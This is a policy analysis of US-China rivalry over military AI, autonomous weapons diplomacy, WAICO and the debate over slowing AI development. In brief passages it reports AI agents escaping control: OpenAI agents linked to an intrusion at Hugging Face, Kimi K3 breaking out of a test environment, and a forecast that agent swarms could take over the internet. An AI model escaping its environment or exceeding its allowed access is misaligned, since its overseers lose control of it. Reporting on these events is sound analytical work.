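Neither text deals with software that finds targets and recommends them to a person. The American directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and China's working paper does not treat autonomy outside the "killing chain", such as in reconnaissance drones, as a humanitarian concern. Yet armies already use target-finding software on a large scale. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree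 on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

### Who signed what

Outside the UN, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems thoroughly, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not prohibit any weapon. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia.

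The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, which are open to a wider group of countries. China's record there differs from the American one:

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
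| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was the mildest of the three. Governments agreed that military AI needed attention and that people should remain responsible for decisions, but made no specific promises. At the conference, China's representative, Tan Jian, opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and asked countries to work through the United Nations, Reuters reported.

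In Seoul, about 60 governments endorsed a more detailed document, which included a provision on human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, and did not publicly identify a clause it objected to. The added detail is one likely reason. Another is China's usual preference for the UN, though that had not stopped it from signing in The Hague. China had acted similarly at the AI safety summits, where it signed the general declaration at Bletchley but not the more specific ministerial statement in Seoul.

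By the summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States had stopped signing too. Reuters reported that 35 of 85 countries signed. Some delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made governments hesitate. That may explain why smaller allies were cautious, but the Trump administration's own reason was that it opposed most international rules on AI. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the general problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears that its rivals will ignore them.

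### One sentence on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the commitment to human control in their accounts of the meeting, and it is the clearest limit on military AI that the two have publicly agreed on.

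The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on is also very short. It does not define human control, and it covers only the decision to launch, not AI in the satellites, radars and software used to detect an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond to a machine's false alarm would still formally be in control. Biden and Xi set up no inspections or further talks on the subject, and Biden left office two months later.

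Earlier American policy went further. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which would include warning systems. Biden's officials repeated the promise in an October 2024 framework on national security AI. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's memorandum on national security AI "and associated guidance". The framework accompanied Biden's memorandum, so the rescission probably covers its nuclear clause too, though a classified annex may have replaced it. Congress wrote a similar policy into the defence law for 2025, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal.

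In September 2026 the two countries remained divided over AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (2026).

### "Misjudgment and an arms race"

Chinese officials spoke about military AI at three international meetings in 2026, and none of them opposed it as such. In June, Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting that military AI had become an "irreversible trend" (Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*, 2026). On 16 September, the defence minister, Dong Jun, opened the Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference, by calling for more risk assessment, shared experience and rules (The Straits Times, *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, 2026).

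Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, gave the most specific statement to the Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua, he said that countries should develop and use military AI prudently and avoid "strategic misjudgment and an arms race" (战略误判和军备竞赛). He opposed using it for indiscriminate attacks or against civilians, and said humans should always keep the final decision.

Fu did not say whether a person should approve each strike or only the order that sends, for example, a hundred drones to hunt for targets in an area. Chinese officials have never publicly settled this, and the 2022 working paper would allow a person to approve only the order as long as someone could call the drones back. Fu also did not propose the usual arms control limits on numbers, spending or types of weapon.

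In the same speech he repeated China's complaint about exclusive "small circles" in technology and promoted its new cooperation organisation, WAICO. He also accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority, according to the Russian news site CNews, summarising a Politico report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, firmly rejected global governance of AI at the same meeting and said countries should keep their sovereignty over it. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there.

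Trump's speech made it easier for Fu to present China as the responsible power. Fu's position was also easier to hold than it sounds, because a country that is behind gains from any norm against racing. Xi arrived in Washington the same day for a summit that also touched on crisis communications between the two militaries.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention's members hold a review conference every five years. The conference that opened on 16 November 2026 had a report by government experts containing "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

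Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law was enough, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, which drew on Reuters and the Swiss foreign ministry.

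From the first day, Russia's delegates objected to the agenda and wanted to limit the European Union and other observers to a single session at the end of the week. The dispute led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, the newsletter The Science Diplomat reported.

Early on Saturday 21 November, delegates agreed on a compromise that Peru helped broker. They will spend 2027 and 2028 writing a text and then decide whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots but no firm commitment to rein them in*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. Both descriptions are fair, because governments have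 moved from discussing whether to have rules to writing them, but the three main opponents conceded nothing on whether the rules will be legally binding.

The press accounts of the Geneva conference do not list China among the opponents or the seven sponsors. Because the conference worked by consensus, China must at least have accepted the result. In 2023 China abstained on a General Assembly resolution that asked the Secretary-General to report on autonomous weapons, while the United States voted in favour and Russia against. A year before the Geneva conference, China (2025) told the Convention's members that it had always taken a "responsible and constructive approach" to military AI.

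The compromise suits China. Unlike Russia and the United States, it has already said that it could accept a treaty, and resistance from the treaty's opponents lets it avoid saying how broad that treaty should be. It will have to say so during drafting. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that select and attack people, as well as those with unpredictable effects. If the drafters instead ban only weapons that have all five of the features China lists, the ban will cover almost no weapons in use.

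### Do they build what they would ban?

Since 2018, critics have accused China of nominally supporting bans on autonomous weapons while building them. The analyst Elsa Kania noted that on the day Chinese diplomats endorsed a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Chinese military writers have treated AI as central to the next stage of war since then.

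CSET researchers led by Ryan Fedasiuk examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, with autonomous vehicles among its main purchases. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to carry out support tasks on its own. The Straits Times reported that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces had been trying to get advanced Nvidia chips.

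This evidence shows that China wants more autonomy in its weapons, but not that it is building what it proposed to ban. None of these systems is known to be both impossible to stop and able to teach itself new abilities, so the charge of hypocrisy fails if taken literally. A better criticism is that the government defined the banned weapon so narrowly that its own programmes could never conflict with the ban.

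The charge against the United States has to be different, because Washington promised human judgment rather than a ban, and some of its recent documents raise doubts about that promise. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. In the doctrine, the Pentagon acknowledged "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but did not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI did not select or strike targets by itself.

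The June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days. In it, Trump said AI must remain "steerable, and controllable", but that companies must not be able to switch off systems the military depends on.

According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created the project on 30 September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and the Army wants to speed up delivery of "autonomous fires" and other systems by the 2028 financial year. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set further deadlines.

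The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects whether they followed the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps towards following the principles. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

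China has no public equivalent of that audit. Its military does not publish its targeting doctrine, and no legislature questions its weapons programmes in public. There is more evidence against the United States partly because outsiders can see more of what it does. Neither this difference in evidence nor China's diplomatic papers can show that the Chinese military controls its weapons more tightly.

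## July to December 2026: China rejects calls to slow AI down

When Fu Cong promoted China's new AI organisation at the Security Council in September 2026, he was following a speech Xi gave on 17 July at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China has held the conference since 2018, but Xi had never attended before, according to *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026).

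Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, said that AI should be a trusted tool and "always under human control". He asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. These are TC260's names for two classes of risk, and the second includes loss of control. In the same passage, Xi asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. The Business Times' *Waico*, a commentary from Singapore, took this as an obvious rebuttal of US policy, and the chip controls are the most likely target. Like TC260, Xi treated loss of control over AI and American restrictions as parts of one problem.

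Xi also said that China wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop with both speed and stability, which is similar to Ding Xuexiang's comparison with a car's brakes. Premier Li Qiang had sounded more worried in June, at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China. Li warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance fell behind, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. He called for faster governance and did not suggest slowing the technology.

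Much of Xi's speech was an offer to poorer countries. China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, open cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and let 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings.

### Who joined WAICO

The day before the speech, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to establish WAICO, the organisation Li had proposed at the same conference in 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, with headquarters in Shanghai, that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, which helped China present WAICO as a partner of the UN.

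The founding members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reported that South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan joined but India did not. No G7 or EU country signed. The total reached 38 within about a month, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report that cites the South China Morning Post.

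The United States had its own group, Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) counted 24 signatories after a summit in June.

| | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | UN General Assembly | China | United States |
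| Started | July 2026 | July 2026 | December 2025 |
| Who takes part | Nearly 170 states | 38 signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan |
| Notable absences | Open to every UN member, though Washington opposed its launch | The whole G7, all EU states, India | China |
| Main business | Discussing AI governance | Sharing technology, aligning national strategies | Supply chains |

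Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Staying in both may become harder, because by August, according to ChinaTechNews, American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not be in both camps. China instead invited members of the American camp to join WAICO. In October it asked the European Commission, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, which cited a Brussels outlet. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in People's Daily that China hoped the United States would join too, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Neither appears to have accepted.

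WAICO is mainly a development body. After the Russian government approved the agreement in November, the Russian business site Klerk summarised it, listing WAICO's tasks as exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. None of these tasks would let WAICO inspect a developer or limit what it builds.

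Participants in a July discussion at Brookings, a Washington think tank, saw WAICO as more about optics than clear commitments. Some thought Chinese companies had done more for other countries by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had. The Business Times commentary argued that WAICO could shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. That seems plausible for standards and training, where habits matter, but it would not make WAICO a check on frontier models.

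At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and some members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian diplomat also attacked "unilateral coercive measures" and the American and Israeli use of AI in war. If other members make similar attacks at WAICO meetings, Western governments will have another reason not to join.

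### The first UN dialogue

Chinese officials say that the UN, not WAICO, should be the main channel for governing AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The General Assembly had created the dialogue by consensus. But CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* records that the United States spoke against it at the Security Council the day before its launch in September 2025.

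The meeting was for discussion and could not set limits on anyone. One co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, called the risks "very real" but said that governments should not stop innovation (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) stressed access and cooperation, and also mentioned human rights.

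The statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, as EJIL: Talk! pointed out. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. Japan's statement also left out human rights, so the division was not simply between democracies and autocracies. Access to the technology was the most common theme and seemed the most likely to produce commitments.

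Brookings noted that in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group, such as companies and researchers, ranked safety first. Beijing's emphasis on access over limits is therefore close to the majority view among governments, which gives it an obvious reason to prefer the UN to a smaller forum. The UN channel is also slow. The dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027, and its mandate currently ends with that meeting.

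### What Amodei, Altman and Musk proposed

According to an Associated Press report, Amodei predicted in his essay of 12 September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He asked AI companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly.

Amodei's central request to the US government was to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling, on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres outside China, and on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. He argued that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

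In the same essay he accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The next day he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

Altman and Musk said they agreed with Amodei about slowing down. Press reports of their support mention the slowdown but not the chip controls. Chinese newspapers nevertheless treated the three executives as partners in a single plan.

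China was less likely to give a friendly answer because a few days earlier the FBI and two other US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless, said many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

### The Chinese replies, by rank

| Speaker | Date | Main complaint | On the danger itself |
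|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, first answer | 14 September | Fear-mongering and vicious competition disrupt global governance | Nothing |
| Foreign Ministry, second answer | 15 September | No single country or enterprise can solve the problem | Wants prompt safeguards against loss of control |
| Commerce Ministry | By 14 September | The United States seeks "technological hegemony" | Nothing in the reported remarks |
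| Chen Yixin, minister of state security | 13 September | American models threaten Chinese infrastructure | Wants a system to prevent and manage AI risks |
| China Daily | 14 September | The plan is "self-serving" | Wants cooperation where neither country can cope alone |
| Global Times | 13 September | The plan is a "Cold War playbook" | Accepts that loss of control is a risk |

The Foreign Ministry's answers are the most authoritative replies because its spokespeople state the government's position to foreigners. Guo Jiakun's first answer was entirely about politics. Apart from the line on fear-mongering, he asked all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively. His second answer was calmer, saying that AI was developing at "an incredible speed" and promising to hold "the bottom line of security", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*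 (2026).

The tone changed partly because the questions differed. The first was partly about Amodei's claim of a Chinese threat, as Global Times noted, while the second included how China assessed the risks. Xi's visit to Washington was also eight days away, which gave China a reason to avoid a second angry headline.

The Commerce Ministry called the essay more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". As Stan pointed out, the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Trump was rejecting the slowdown at the time. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that on 14 September he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the alarm was a "hoax". The ministry had a stronger case on chips, since the controls that Amodei wanted to keep and tighten were already American policy.

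Chen Yixin was the most senior person on the list, but his article may not have been a reply, since it came out only a day after the essay. CNA reported his warning that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information systems. In the reported passages, he asked only for stronger security at home, though his fear might also have led him to welcome a slowdown by the companies that make these models.

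China Daily described the slowdown as the latest American attempt to hold China back. It said the restrictions were moving to software because controls on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. But the editorial also called the coming talks with Washington an opportunity for "practical engagement", according to *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Global Times was harsher, calling the plan "hypocritical and short-sighted" and arguing that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

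Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers and industry commentators, who don't speak for the government. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, called the proposal hostile, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said no company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

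### Do the objections hold?

No Chinese official said outright that the alarm about AI was overblown. Guo's remark about "fear-mongering" came closest, but he may have meant talk of a Chinese threat. The trade researcher Li Yong was blunter in Global Times, calling the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

As a general claim, this charge conflicts with China's own documents. On the day of Guo's first answer, TC260 warned that AI was starting to improve itself, perhaps beyond human control. In June, Li Qiang had warned about losing control of AI. There had also been real incidents, including the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which CNA attributed to escaped OpenAI agents, and Kimi K3's escape from its British test environment in August.

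The charge is stronger against Amodei's specific forecast. Breaking out of a test environment falls far short of taking over the internet, and six to 12 months is a very short time. The forecast period ends between March and September 2027, so nobody can yet say he was wrong. No Chinese official publicly disputed the forecast.

The objection about American dominance is the best supported, because Amodei openly said that he wanted to keep China behind. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society raised the difficulty in the same Associated Press report: if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

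Amodei's plan could protect a lead and still reflect sincere concern about the danger. Its two parts, a slowdown and chip controls, depend on each other because American companies would lose ground by slowing down unless something also slowed their Chinese rivals. The controls therefore seem necessary to Washington, while Beijing sees the slowdown as an excuse for them. China Daily and Global Times mostly ignored what the American companies themselves would lose. By 30 November both Amodei and Altman had said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had done real competitive harm. If true, that contradicts Ma's prediction, but the only evidence so far is the companies' own statements.

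China Daily compared the three companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said that a safety framework without China was "not quite global". The complaint about procedure is fair, since three American executives had publicly agreed with one another before any Chinese developer had a say. It is less fair to Amodei's essay, in which he said that a worldwide slowdown would need China.

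The same criticism applies to WAICO. China drafted the agreement, signed it with 28 partners, and only then invited the Commission and the United States. The UN, Beijing's preferred alternative, is not considering any proposal that would limit a frontier model. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said in July that governments and companies should not wait for all 193 member states to agree before acting to protect children. The phrase "no single country or enterprise" can be a good argument for including everyone, but in practice it can also delay any limit until everyone agrees.

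According to CNA, Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable through technical standards, regulation and state oversight. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that Chinese and American experts largely agreed on the risks but framed and ranked them differently.

Amodei's argument was about time, not whether AI could be governed. Standards and tests work only if people can write them before dangerous systems arrive. China's schedule is a weakness here because its mandatory safety standard for agents is expected around the end of 2027, after the period his forecast covers. The engineering rules will come too late if he is roughly right, though there will be time for them if he is badly wrong.

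Chinese officials have made AI products wait for regulation before. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and released many of them once the rules took effect. The delay affected public launches but not the training of more capable models, which Amodei wanted to slow.

### The Washington summit

Xi and Trump had agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted these talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after WAICO's founding.

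Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced the results on 26 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said that they would set up a "communication channel for AI-related incidents" and a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the "next round" in November. The phrase "next round" suggests that China counted the talks officials had planned to hold before the summit as the first round.

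The American account also mentioned the channel and the dialogue, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" sounds fake. Chinese officials continued to say "artificial intelligence".

The two sides did not publicly say what would count as an incident. A channel for reporting escaped agents would be quite different from one for complaints about hacking or distillation, and each government would probably prefer receiving reports to making them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described China's one-page statement on the whole summit as "light on details".

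Trump limited the agreement's scope within hours. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a country with such a big lead, which he put at a year or more, should not open up its AI to a rival. After the summit both governments opposed a slowdown, Trump because the United States was ahead and Beijing partly because it believed a slowdown was meant to keep China behind.

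On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether China had moved towards the American preference for bilateral talks. Guo replied that the UN should still be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further on 23 October, saying that the two countries had "both the capability and the responsibility" to govern AI together and should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang's call for two countries to discuss global rules is in tension with Guo's statement that no single country could find a solution, and it suggests that Beijing objects less to small groups when it belongs to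 them.

The November round apparently did not take place. Trump and Xi were both due at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI there, according to the South China Morning Post. They may have met privately, though governments usually announce the first results of a summit. The status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December.

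### The Hong Kong forum

On 30 November Amodei and Altman published new essays. Amodei set out five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Two days later Chinese specialists discussed the essays at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The South China Morning Post covered the panel, and The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* summarised the Post's report for Indian readers. The word "Leaders" is misleading, because the three main speakers were advisers and scholars who were not announcing policy.

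Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," Gao said, arguing that regulators should work on making systems trustworthy and not hold back progress over any single worry. But Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

That exception could be large. The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and an AI that builds its successor is an obvious example of a system that might exceed its design. Gao would limit particular systems with a dangerous property and Amodei would limit the speed of the whole process, but the two rules might restrict much of the same work at the most advanced laboratories.

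Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who advises the State Council, moderated the session and raised a problem for Gao's approach. He doubted that the companies building the leading models would know in advance when one was about to cross its limits, which would make a rule against such systems hard to apply. He did not conclude that developers should slow down, however. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, he said that self-improvement had already begun and preferred continuous attention to how models behave.

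Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and the market, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace of AI. Gong called AI a human-built engineering system and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The comparison supports more regulation than Gong may have intended. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground all aircraft of the same type after a crash, while China does not require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

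Gong did ask for one of aviation's rules, mandatory incident reports. California and the EU already require them from the largest AI developers, and China's chatbot rules require companies to report forbidden content. Gong also wanted Beijing and Washington to put their new incident channel into practice, starting with a shared definition of an AI accident and a list of incidents each side must report.

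## How rivalry has shaped domestic AI rules since 2022

By the autumn of 2026, American and Chinese officials had both rejected a slowdown, each citing the other side as a reason. Both worry that a country that takes precautions will lose ground to one that does not. Researchers have studied this problem with simple mathematical models for more than a decade, and the models help identify which facts about the two countries matter.

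### A race between two teams

The best-known model, from Oxford University, is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the probability that the project succeeds equals that team's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 therefore has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

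Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on "enmity". At enmity 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.7, both know this, and enmity is 0.5, so each team values the other's success at half its own. If A takes every precaution, its score (capability minus safety level) is −0.1. B can then win with a safety level just under 0.8, which gives it almost an 80% chance of success. Letting A win would be worth only 0.5 to B, so B lowers its safety level and A has to respond. This continues until A's safety level has fallen to 0.4. B would then need a safety level below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting A win is worth exactly 0.2 to B, half of A's 40% chance of success. B therefore gives up, and A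 wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is therefore:

| A's lead over B | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

American supporters of chip controls can cite the rows, since a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Supporters of talks with Beijing can cite the columns, since lower enmity does the same. The two policies may also work against each other. If chip controls increased A's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, A's safety would stay at 0.4.

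Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the risk of disaster rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a leader takes more risks when it knows a rival is close. With two teams, enmity 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average disaster risk of 50% if neither team knows either capability, and 67% if both teams know both.

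The model leaves out government regulation and enforceable agreements between the teams. It also assumes that safety always slows the teams down, which Ding Xuexiang denied at Davos when he compared safety to a car's brakes. His comparison fits a chatbot that customers will not buy until they trust it, but it fits less well when a laboratory must choose between testing an AI model for three more months and using it to build the next one.

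Real people do not behave quite like the teams in the model either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that the country behind may be the more reckless one.

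*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model, in which three competing laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts in 18 months. Under a common rule on research, this would take 69 months. Each laboratory gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. These numbers are illustrative and assume that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the top of a range. The model is about companies that could all come under one rule, but no authority exists that could impose one on both the United States and China.

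### Chip controls and the "China will win" argument

The strictest US response to the rivalry was to restrict hardware exports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and a year later the department extended the rules to cover them. DeepSeek used some of those weaker chips to train the model behind R1.

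R1 seemed to show that the export controls had failed, which could have ended the policy. But in January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls more important than before. The Trump administration wavered, stopping sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowing them again in July, and agreeing in December to sales of the stronger H200.

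US export controls still covered the best chips and chipmaking equipment in September 2026, according to *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. But the Trump administration had not punished smuggling through Southeast Asia harshly, and Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres there. Beijing had discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip to build up Chinese suppliers. Washington was cautious because China supplies rare earths that American weapons need.

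American politicians used China mainly as an argument against domestic AI rules. When California considered SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI opposed it, arguing partly that a technology so important to national security should have federal rules. In 2025 House Speaker Mike Johnson defended keeping a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the budget bill by saying that national security would suffer if Democratic states smothered AI with regulation (Daily Caller News Foundation's *Johnson Says Hotly Contested Provision Will Stay Tucked Away*). After the Senate removed the ban, Trump asked Congress for a single federal standard and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us" (Feedbagel's *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*).

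In March 2026, Speaker Johnson and other House Republican leaders said Congress had to act on Trump's new AI framework to "beat China in the global AI race" (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). Four days later, Johnson promised to "regulate only where we must" (Office of the Speaker, 2026).

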